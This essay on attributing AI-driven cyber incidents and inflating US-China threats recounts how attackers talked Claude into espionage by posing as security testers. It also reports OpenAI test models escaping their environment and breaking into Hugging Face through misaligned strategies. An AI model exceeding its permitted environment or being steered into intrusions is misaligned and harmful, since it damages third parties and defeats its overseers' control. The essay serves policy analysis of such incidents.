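The best test so far of the table's first row is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), hackers used Claude against roughly thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The hackers persuaded Claude to cooperate by telling it that it was testing defenses for a security firm. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September, banned the accounts over the following ten days, and attributed it with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

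The case had features of both kinds. The attacker was foreign and some of the targets were governments, but the tool was American and its safeguards had failed. An engineer could have described it as a flaw in a commercial product that let people prompt it to carry out break-ins.

American legislators mostly treated the campaign as a threat from China. In a letter asking Anthropic's chief executive to testify, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) presented it as evidence of what Chinese state hackers could now do with American AI "even when providers maintain strong safeguards", which largely cleared the company of blame. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, warned in Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) of "machine-speed cyber aggression from adversaries like China". The committee announced its December hearing with a warning about Chinese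 efforts to "weaponize AI".

At that hearing (House Homeland Security Committee, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026), Republican Andy Ogles called the technology "the next arms race" and said of the committee's work, "This is not about slowing innovation." Democrat Shri Thanedar also treated China as the main threat, and criticized President Trump on those grounds for agreeing to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips there. Democrat Delia Ramirez instead submitted a statement about the Department of Homeland Security's use of AI to watch Americans.

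Ogles responded differently the following August, after an OpenAI model broke into outside systems during testing. He joined Ramirez in asking OpenAI for a briefing (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026).

Anthropic framed its own case as both a shared hazard and a national-security threat. Logan Graham, who leads its team studying dangerous capabilities, began to describe a shared hazard when he told the hearing that the threat "is not unique to Claude and affects all AI models", since Chinese developers' models would be open to the same tricks. But his recommendations were for the American side: government testing of models, faster sharing of threat intelligence, better AI for defenders, and a continued American lead in computing power. Two weeks earlier, in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) had told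 a Senate subcommittee on behalf of Anthropic that the campaign was "a harbinger, not an anomaly", and had mainly asked for strict controls on chip exports.

These remedies would benefit Anthropic commercially, because it sells defensive AI and competes with Chinese laboratories. Commercial interest is probably not the whole explanation, though, because the company had given up customers by barring firms with majority Chinese ownership.

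The prediction about framing was largely correct, but the measures that members discussed, such as renewing a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, belong to ordinary politics. On 2 December, Chhabra had urged the administration to resist pressure to sell China chips of the H200 class, which are close in performance to Nvidia's best. By the hearing on 17 December, Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. In the Copenhagen School's terms, several people made a securitizing move, but the one person who could have authorized the measure they most wanted did the opposite. Nobody had died or lost electricity, and a more harmful attack might have changed his decision.

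### The doubts

Some security researchers doubted the report. In heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Daniel Card calls it a "marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler doubts that the attackers could get results from AI that nobody else could. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* adds the objection that agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human help. But by August 2026, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, several incidents had shown that AI could hack real systems from start to finish. The skeptics were right, though, that the campaign was less impressive than the headlines suggested. Anthropic itself reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented credentials, and Graham testified that the campaign used no fundamentally new techniques. The day after publishing its announcement, Anthropic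 also had to correct the claim that the model had made thousands of requests per second. It had made thousands in total, often several per second.

The complaint about evidence was stronger. Kevin Beaumont pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other defenders check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* noted that the report also gave no hint of how Anthropic had identified the culprit. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking.

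Graham supplied some of the missing reasoning a month later. The operators kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks, and took Chinese national holidays off. Their targets matched known targets of the Chinese state, and the network they used to hide their activity also suggested Chinese state involvement. Graham added that Anthropic had shared technical indicators privately with partners. Working hours alone would prove little, because several countries share China's time zone and a careful impostor could copy a schedule. The hours, holidays and choice of targets together make the attribution likely, though outsiders still have to trust Anthropic about the underlying data. Congress accepted the attribution before any of this evidence was public.

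A few critics objected to the framing itself. Some researchers in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* suspected fear-mongering meant to promote the idea of a race between the United States and China. Senator Chris Murphy reacted to the report with alarm, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the companies they govern. These suspicions are hard to reconcile, since a race narrative usually helps companies avoid regulation.

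### What practitioners fear

The legislators' reaction matters more because national-security professionals see things similarly. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 of them for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the United States government, and the median length of service was ten years. When asked to rank the threats that advanced AI poses to the country, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three. Automated disinformation came next with 51%, followed by security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI, with 39% each. The survey also found that 54% expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China.

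This ranking suggests that respondents would be receptive to a claim that a foreign actor was to blame. But they also take loss of control seriously. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, with the middle half of answers ranging from 15% to 75%. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Respondents feared a nuclear accident more than a deliberate nuclear attack, so some of them might well be open to an account that treats a military AI accident as a danger to all sides.

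The sample is small and skewed toward people who already work on AI, more than 93% of whom had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe, supported the survey. The survey closed before the July break-ins became public, so the fear of losing control may have grown since.

Respondents said that no institution has a mechanism for acting on a warning sign of lost control. Officials who suspect foreign hackers have agencies to call and laws to use, but they have almost nothing to turn to if they suspect an AI is acting on its own. Even officials who fear both dangers may therefore treat an unclear incident as a foreign attack, because they know how to handle one.

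## Blaming a hostile state for an ambiguous technical failure

Attribution means working out who or what caused an incident. A government has to decide who is responsible before it can threaten or punish anyone, so an error in attribution affects the rest of its response.

Investigators first have to establish whether there was an attack, because pumps also burn out and ships also blow up by accident. If there was, they look for the machines involved, then the people who operated them, then whoever gave the orders. After the imagined Columbus blackout, the utility's logs would probably show within days that its own AI agent had sent the fatal commands. Finding out why could take months. The agent might have misjudged the fault on its own, an outsider might have fed it false readings, or somebody in China might have trained a hidden instruction into the model. Researchers cannot yet read a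 model's weights well enough to rule out a hidden instruction.

The evidence for blaming a state consists of technical traces, the attackers' habits, such as their working hours and choice of targets, and secret intelligence. Secret intelligence is often the most convincing, but governments can rarely publish it without losing the source. The traces are slow to follow because attackers route their connections through hacked computers in other countries, whose police may take weeks to answer a request. AI now speeds up part of the work. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, used AI agents to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events from a break-in, which took hours instead of days according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company learned what the intruder had done but not who the intruder was.

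Ministers and reporters want a culprit named on the first day, and a known enemy is the easiest to name. This is partly reasonable, since an enemy usually has the motive, the skill and a record of similar acts. But intelligence agencies spend most of their effort watching enemies, so most of the records they search are about enemies. The affected company may also prefer this explanation, because being breached by a foreign army makes it look less careless than being breached by a teenager.

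### Five early suspicions

The table lists five cases in which people suspected a foreign enemy but later investigators pointed to another explanation. The cases are famous because the suspicion was probably wrong, so they cannot show how often such errors happen.

| Incident | First suspicion | Later finding | Time to correction | Done by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Maine*, 1898 | A Spanish mine | Probably a fire on board, though some still dispute it | 78 years | War with Spain |
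| Second Gulf of Tonkin "attack", 1964 | North Vietnamese torpedo boats | No attack | Doubts within hours, official study public after 41 years | Air strikes and a resolution that opened the way to full-scale war |
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Iraq | Two Californian teenagers and an Israeli mentor | About three weeks | No retaliation |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Al-Qaeda or Iraq | An American Army scientist, according to the FBI | Almost seven years | Invasion of Iraq, in which the letters were a minor argument |
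| Illinois water pump, 2011 | Hackers in Russia | An ordinary breakdown | Under two weeks | Alarmed headlines |

The American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbor in February 1898, killing about 260 sailors, while Spain was fighting a rebellion in Cuba. Spain proposed a joint inquiry, and the United States refused. Spanish investigators noted that witnesses had seen neither the column of water nor the dead fish that a mine should have produced. An American naval board blamed a mine anyway, but admitted it could not say who had laid it. Newspapers had already blamed Spain, and Congress declared war ten weeks after the explosion. In 1976 a team under Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that a coal fire had probably set off the ammunition stored beside it. The United States might have fought Spain over Cuba anyway.

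The Tonkin error was easier to make because North Vietnamese boats really had attacked an American destroyer, the *Maddox*, on 2 August 1964. Two nights later, in bad weather, the *Maddox* and a second destroyer spent hours firing at what their crews took for more boats. The patrol's commander, John Herrick, soon cabled that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports, and he advised a full review before any further action. President Johnson ordered air strikes that day, partly because officials believed that intercepted messages confirmed the attack. Within three days Congress authorized him to use force in Southeast Asia. In a study that the National Security Agency released in 2005, Robert Hanyok, one of its historians, found that no attack had happened that night and that the agency's staff had left out most of the intercepts that contradicted the reported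 attack.

Solar Sunrise was the American government's name for a series of break-ins at military computer networks in February 1998, when the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq over weapons inspections. Some of the connections ran through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Baghdad. The intruders included teenagers in California, whose homes the FBI searched on 25 February. Two days earlier, the United Nations had reached an agreement with Iraq that averted the strikes. If the talks had failed sooner, the bombing might have begun while Iraq was still a suspect.

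The anthrax letters killed five people in the weeks after 11 September 2001, and their text praised Allah and called for death to America. In October ABC News falsely reported that tests had found an additive typical of Iraqi weapons. The FBI turned fairly soon to American scientists, but it pursued the wrong one for years. In 2008 it named Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist who had just killed himself, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove his guilt. In 2003, long after investigators had begun looking at home, Secretary of State Colin Powell reminded the Security Council of the letters while arguing that Iraq had anthrax, though he did not say that Iraq had sent them.

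In Illinois, state analysts linked a burnt-out pump at a rural water district to a login from Russia five months earlier. The login was by a contractor who was on vacation there and had checked the system at the district's request. His username was next to the Russian address in the log, but nobody phoned him before the analysts circulated their report.

A phone call or a search warrant could settle the Illinois and California cases, and nobody had retaliated yet. The evidence about the *Maine* was underwater, and the Tonkin intercepts stayed in secret files. In those two cases and Iraq, the government had other reasons to act, so the false accusation probably mattered most because it ended an argument already under way. An AI incident with a Chinese link might resemble the *Maine* and Tonkin cases, because the decisive evidence could be on a company's servers in Beijing.

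### Planted evidence

Attackers sometimes plant evidence that points to another country. On 9 February 2018, malicious software later called Olympic Destroyer knocked out the website and wireless network of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony. Researchers found that it resembled tools used by several countries' hackers. One hidden record in the file matched a North Korean group exactly, but analysts at the security firm Kaspersky noticed that the record did not fit the surrounding code and concluded that someone had forged it. The Washington Post reported later that month that American intelligence blamed Russia's military intelligence agency, and in 2020 the United States charged six of the agency's officers. Russia had a motive, since the Olympic authorities had barred its national team over doping.

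A clue is weaker evidence if an impostor might have planted it. Suppose North Korean hackers leave a certain trace in 60% of their attacks and other hackers leave it by chance in 3% of theirs. Finding the trace multiplies the odds that North Korea was responsible by 20. If other hackers would plant it in 30% of their attacks, finding it only doubles those odds.

### The suspect nobody considers

Investigators can also read every clue honestly and still blame the wrong party because the true culprit is not on their list. For example, a sophisticated, fully automated break-in at an American company might be the work of a hostile state, criminals, or an AI model that has escaped from its developer's tests. To find the probability that each suspect is responsible, Bayes' rule multiplies the suspect's probability before the evidence by the chance that this suspect would have produced the evidence,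 then divides by the sum of these products for all the suspects.

| Suspect | Before | Chance of such an attack | Product | After | After, if nobody considers the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.200 | 48% | 78% |
| Criminals | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.055 | 13% | 22% |
| Escaped AI model | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.160 | 39% | – |

The attack's sophistication rules out most criminals, but it doesn't help officials tell whether the state or the AI model was responsible, since either would very likely attack this way. Officials who consider all three suspects think the state is about as likely to be guilty as not. Those who don't consider the model are 78% sure the state is guilty, which might be enough for sanctions.

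More evidence can make this worse. Suppose investigators then learn that the intruder ignored everything a thief could sell and read technical test material instead, and that a state would do this 10% of the time, criminals 2% and an escaped model 50%. If investigators consider all three suspects, the probability that the state is responsible falls to 20% and the probability for the model rises to 79%. If they leave out the model, the probability for the state rises to 95%. Evidence that should have greatly weakened the case against the state makes officials nearly certain of its guilt, because criminals are the only other suspects and are even less likely to behave this way.

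The starting figure of 20% for an escaped model is generous, and most officials before 2026 would surely have put it lower. But even if they had started at 2%, the probability would have reached 27% after the second clue, whereas it would have stayed at zero if they had left an escaped model off the list.

### Five days in July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its internal infrastructure. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible or which model had powered the agents. It considered two possibilities, a commercial model that somebody had tricked past its safeguards or an open-weight model without any. Both suggest that a person chose a model for an attack, and both turned out to be wrong. Four days later Clément Delangue, the chief executive, still assumed that people had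 started the attack. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that the company had probably caught it before "the initiating humans were put in the loop".

A state was a reasonable suspect because Anthropic had attributed the 2025 espionage campaign to a Chinese state group. Criminals were also reasonable suspects, because the security firm Sysdig had said earlier in July that it had documented a ransomware attack run entirely by an AI agent. There was even a public hint of the third possibility, that an AI company's own model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts that on 20 July OpenAI described a separate case in which it had paused an unreleased model that got out of its test environment.

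Hugging Face blamed no state in its disclosure, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) noted that the company had made no public attribution. Nobody quoted in that article or in Forlini's, both from 20 July, blamed a state either. This restraint is notable because Washington was already anxious about China. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3 the week before, and according to Axios the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models.

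American models had refused to help Hugging Face analyze the attack because their safeguards did not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the company used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing firm Z.ai. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, took this as a reason to loosen the limits on American models. "We're only making ourselves less competitive", he wrote. Sacks accused nobody of the break-in but still treated it as part of a contest with China, so correctly identifying the attacker would not have undermined his argument.

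OpenAI also did not know at first that its own tests had caused the breach at Hugging Face. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk by OpenAI staff, the company contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI. On 19 July it linked an intrusion into its own systems to its tests of models' hacking skills. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them because the intruder had used them. OpenAI realized only then that the two intrusions were part of the same incident.

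On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were responsible. The announcement came twelve days after the first entry, which Fortune (2026) dates to 9 July. One clue resembled the second clue in the example above. Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's chief science officer, said the intruder had been browsing cybersecurity datasets and not looking for anything a human attacker could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

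The restraint of those five days is less impressive than it may seem, because nobody had died, the victim was a private company, and no foreign address had turned up in the logs that a politician could cite publicly. The same break-in at a naval shipyard during a standoff over Taiwan would have been a much harder test of that restraint. Twelve days is also longer than Congress took to act after the Gulf of Tonkin incident.

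### Blaming the model

Once it was known that OpenAI's models had carried out the hack, people disagreed about how much to blame the company. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told the Associated Press that switching off safeguards is a human decision and that talk of an AI acting alone draws some of the blame away from the company (*OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In the same article, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University saw the highest level of autonomy yet in a language model's hacking. The two views are compatible, since a company can be responsible for something that none of its staff chose or foresaw.

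Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that words like "rogue" can derail official inquiries by drawing attention to the model and away from management's decisions. If nobody is held accountable for an escaped model, a frightened public will look for someone to blame, and may settle on a foreign government. But "misaligned" also conveys information that an account focused only on the company would leave out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the incident mainly as a security problem and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Other developers' models might do the same, so rivals share this hazard.

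Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues instead that officials should not sort models into good and bad by country of origin. Sherman's reason is that an American model attacked an American company, which defended itself with a Chinese model. Sherman still regards China's use of AI agents for hacking as a serious threat.

### Getting the name right sooner

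Developers' logs are probably the best protection against a false accusation. Hugging Face could reconstruct the intrusion from its own records, but only OpenAI's records showed whose models were responsible. Even so, OpenAI made the final connection through a conversation that might easily have happened later. Companies could shorten the delay by checking their own test systems as soon as somebody reports an unexplained AI attack. This works poorly for open-weight models, because any logs are with whoever runs the model, not necessarily the developer.

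Prompt disclosure also helps, provided that the victim is frank about what it does not know. Hugging Face published within days and admitted that it could not identify the model, which made it harder for others to make confident guesses. The company responsible for an incident has less reason to disclose it promptly. OpenAI's admission led to inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. A company that expected such inquiries might be tempted to keep quiet, even while the public suspected China.

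For this reason, someone outside the company has to check what happened. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the two companies' first accounts of the intrusion differed in important ways. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to verify what had happened, and METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study dangerous AI behavior, to assess the models. In September, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported that researchers who reviewed the activity had traced it back to May, nearly two months before the breach. But OpenAI chose its own reviewers, and an investigator it could not choose would be more convincing, especially to a foreign government that expects to be blamed.

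### Excusing a real attack

Officials who have learned to suspect accidents can make the opposite error and mistake an attack for an accident. A state could make its agents look like an escaped model by having them wander through a network without an obvious purpose, just as the hackers behind Olympic Destroyer imitated North Koreans. It could also admit that its model was responsible but claim that nobody ordered the attack. That claim has been more believable since July 2026. A government that hears it should ask for the logs and count a refusal as evidence of intent, though not proof, because an innocent state might also want to hide what its models can do.

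In March 2010 the South Korean warship *Cheonan* broke apart and sank near the disputed sea border with North Korea, killing 46 sailors. As with the *Maine*, the cause was unclear at first. Officials played down the idea of an attack, and other suggested causes included an old mine, a reef and metal fatigue. Salvage crews raised the wreck and dredged up parts of a torpedo. Eight weeks after the sinking, investigators from South Korea and several other countries, including Sweden, blamed a North Korean submarine. North Korea denied it, and even a careful international inquiry did not persuade Russia and China, the governments closest to North Korea, to endorse the finding. South Korea then cut off most trade with the North, having lost little by waiting for the investigation.

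Waiting is harder while an attack continues, but stopping it seldom requires knowing who is behind it. Hugging Face shut the intruder out and replaced the stolen credentials without knowing who the culprit was. A utility in Columbus could likewise, on the first night, stop its AI agents from controlling the switches, and Washington could warn every other utility to do the same. Retaliation does require knowing who attacked, and a government that expects another attack within hours may feel unable to wait eight weeks to find out.

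## Overestimating what a rival can do

A government that blames the right country can still misjudge how strong that country is. The morning after the imagined blackout in Columbus, the president would want to know what else Chinese AI could do to the United States. If his advisers thought China was about to take the lead in AI, a crash program would look much more sensible than recalling faulty software.

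Threat inflation means presenting a rival as more capable or more hostile than the evidence supports. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, who edited *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), judge a warning against what a disinterested analysis would justify. Disinterested analysts are hard to find in a crisis, so it is more practical to look for the signs Chaim Kaufmann lists in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), a study of the case for invading Iraq. They are claims beyond what independent experts find plausible, circular reasoning, double standards in handling evidence, and worst-case claims on several largely unrelated questions. Honest mistakes should sometimes understate a threat, so a long run of errors that overstate it is suspicious.

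### Why estimates drift upward

Estimates of a rival's capabilities can be too high even when nobody is lying. Forces take years to build, so military planners prepare for what a rival could do by the time those forces are ready, which is usually more than it will do. Analysts also have a reason to estimate high, because missing a real threat can end their careers and the money spent on an exaggerated one is mostly other people's.

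Suppose an analyst thinks a rival has between 0 and 200 missiles, with every number equally likely. If her superiors blamed her equally for each missile she missed and each one she imagined, her safest answer would be 100. If they blame her four times as much for each missile she misses, her safest answer is 160, although she thinks there is an 80% chance that the true number is lower. A planner who mistakes 160 for the analyst's best guess and adds a margin of 50% will prepare for 240 missiles, which is more than the analyst thought possible.

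Secrecy prolongs such errors because officials with contrary evidence often cannot publish it. The agency that would operate the new weapons, the firm that would build them and the politician who accuses the government of weakness all gain from a high estimate of the rival's capabilities. Scholars of threat inflation disagree about how much to blame these interests and how much to blame psychology or honest uncertainty. Better evidence may do little to persuade people who benefit from an overestimate, though it can correct an honest mistake.

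### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), then used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, and leaks from the Gaither report, a secret study for President Eisenhower, encouraged this belief. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by 1961, or 1962 at the latest. The estimate was of what Soviet factories could produce if Moscow chose to, but that condition soon dropped out of the public debate. The columnist Joseph Alsop told readers to expect 1,000 Soviet ICBMs in 1961 against 70 American ones. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, predicted 3,000 within three years. One of his informants was a former aide who had become an executive at Convair, the maker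 of the American Atlas missile.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in 1961 |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | As many as 500 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| August 1960 | 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA), 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Later evidence | About 4 |

In August 1960, US agencies with much the same evidence disagreed about how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have. The Air Force, which would operate the American ICBMs, gave the highest estimate, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Even the lowest was about twelve times the actual number.

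U-2 spy planes had found no ICBMs deployed outside the test sites, but they had photographed only part of the country before the Soviets shot one down in May 1960 and the flights over it ended. Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap but would not reveal secret intelligence to prove it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to American fears by boasting that a single factory had produced 250 missiles in a year. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the gap in 1960. The CIA director briefed him that July, and historians still disagree about how much he learned. In February 1961 Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that he had found no gap, and the White House disowned the remark.

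Satellite photographs settled the question of the missile gap. The first film that the Air Force recovered from a Corona satellite, in August 1960, covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961, analysts had seen enough of the likely launch sites to cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. The first Soviet ICBM was enormous and took many hours to prepare, so Khrushchev had decided to build very few and wait for a better one. The United States already had dozens of ICBMs, as well as missiles on submarines, so it was ahead.

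In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for ten more Polaris missile submarines and for twice the capacity to produce Minuteman ICBMs. The satellite evidence came six months later and did not reverse these decisions. By 1967 the United States had 41 Polaris submarines and 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Fear of a missile gap was only one cause, since both programs had begun under Eisenhower and the Air Force wanted far more Minutemen than it got. But McNamara said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

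### Errors in both directions

An earlier scare, the bomber gap, followed a similar course. At an air show in 1955, Soviet pilots apparently flew the same heavy bombers past foreign observers twice. American intelligence came to expect the Soviets to have several hundred such bombers by the end of the decade, and in 1956 Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than Eisenhower had requested. The Soviets had fewer than 200 in 1960.

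American intelligence has also underestimated its rivals. On 20 September 1949 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviets had tested one three weeks earlier. President Truman announced the test that month and ordered work on a hydrogen bomb the following January. Underestimating a rival can also start a race, because people are shocked when they learn what the rival can do.

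After the embarrassment of the missile gap, analysts underestimated how many ICBMs the Soviets would build in the later 1960s. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter publicized these errors in 1974, and in 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, reexamine the evidence about Soviet forces. Team B overcorrected. It suggested that the Soviets might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when they had about 235. It also found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret, a claim that no failed search could disprove.

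Inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War found a nuclear program much more advanced than Western agencies had thought. In 2002 American agencies made the opposite mistake, concluding that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. Other governments had shared some of these beliefs, but the White House presented doubtful evidence as settled. Officials cited Iraq's purchases of aluminum tubes as proof that it was enriching uranium, although the Energy Department's specialists thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets.

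Kaufmann argues that the press and the opposition did not catch the exaggeration partly because of the government's control over which intelligence became public, the president's authority in foreign affairs, and the shock of 11 September. A deadly AI incident could have a similar effect. Fewer people would want to be seen questioning the evidence about China's abilities, even if it were no stronger than the week before.

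### Measuring China's AI

Claims about AI are milder than Kennedy's, because American officials usually say that the United States is ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes China as "trailing substantially" in a recording played in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson called the possible loss of the lead a national security threat, according to Chen (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Any exaggeration is therefore mostly about how soon China could overtake the United States and what it would do then.

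The closest equivalent to the Corona photographs is now public. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used commercial satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They used the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate the chips inside. They put the site's computing power at roughly 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, and the top of the range is about 12%. The largest site in Epoch AI's records for August 2024 had the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s, so by this measure China is a little over two years behind.

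Comparing single sites leaves out much of each country's computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of five to one, compared with fourteen to one for the single sites. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, roughly twelve times the capacity of Huawei's site, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

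Other measures suggest that China's shortage will last. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. American policy could ease the shortage faster than Chinese engineering could. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, calculates that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

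The test scores described earlier suggest a much smaller gap, a few percent. One reason is that Chinese developers use computing power efficiently. They also benefit from distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. And when all the best models score near the maximum on a test, comparing their scores no longer helps to tell which is better. A country can therefore come close on tests with far less hardware. But hardware also limits how many copies of a model it can run, which would matter a great deal if millions of AI agents were doing research or defending networks.

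Estimates of China's lag in months depend on the pace of progress as well as the size of the gap. If the best Chinese model scores 8 points below the best American one and American scores are rising by 2 points a month, China is four months behind. If American progress doubles in speed, the same 8-point gap amounts to a two-month lag, although China has not narrowed it. Published figures in late 2026 range from four months in the Mozilla report to "up to nine months" in Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), which links the Chinese labs' difficulties to export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

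tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that it matters more what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. They separate the abilities China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it derives from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage or distillation. If the second kind is large, an American slowdown would slow China as well. This weakens a common argument against slowing down, that China would simply carry on and overtake.

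Unreleased models are the hardest to judge. Public tests cover only models that outsiders can use, and one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July was more capable than anything the company had released. The American lead may therefore be larger than the tests show. Chinese companies or the Chinese military could also have better models than they admit to, although the shortage of chips limits how much better. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. A satellite can photograph a data center's cooling towers but not the model running inside, and after an incident worried officials might assume the worst about what they can't see.

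### Does China want to win such a race?

A threat estimate depends on what a rival chooses to do as well as what it can do. The Soviet Union could have built hundreds of ICBMs by 1961 but chose not to, and China's choices about AI are in dispute.

In a 2025 article in The Wire China, University of Cambridge AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and independent researcher Kristy Loke argued that China was not racing toward AGI. They found no sign of a Manhattan Project, and most influential policy advisers in China doubted that AGI was near. Beijing wanted AI to spread through the economy, partly to shift the economy away from low-cost exports. Transformer notes that the official AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and in the latest Five-Year Plan, the government promises only to "explore development paths" toward general AI.

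*When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, traces how technology companies have used the idea of a race to seek looser regulation, military contracts and export controls. Transformer's article, by one of his co-authors, gives examples. Sam Altman reportedly warned American spy agencies in 2017 that the Chinese had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public funding to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

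This resembles Convair's interest in the missile gap, but a company that benefits from a claim can still be right about it. Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, while Nvidia says America wins by selling more chips there. The idea of a race therefore looks more like a shared assumption that each company adapts to its own needs than a coordinated campaign. China, meanwhile, gains from seeming unthreatening, and its Foreign Ministry dismisses American warnings as fear-mongering.

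Some specialists on China think the country is seriously pursuing AGI. Researchers at CSET, a center at Georgetown University, agree that China is ahead in putting AI to use but find that it has "by no means de-emphasized" state support for AGI. China backs several approaches at once, including AI modeled on the brain and AI that learns through robots. On this view, American analysts who look only for giant language models may underestimate China. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* adds that the United States and its allies have no reliable system for tracking China's progress.

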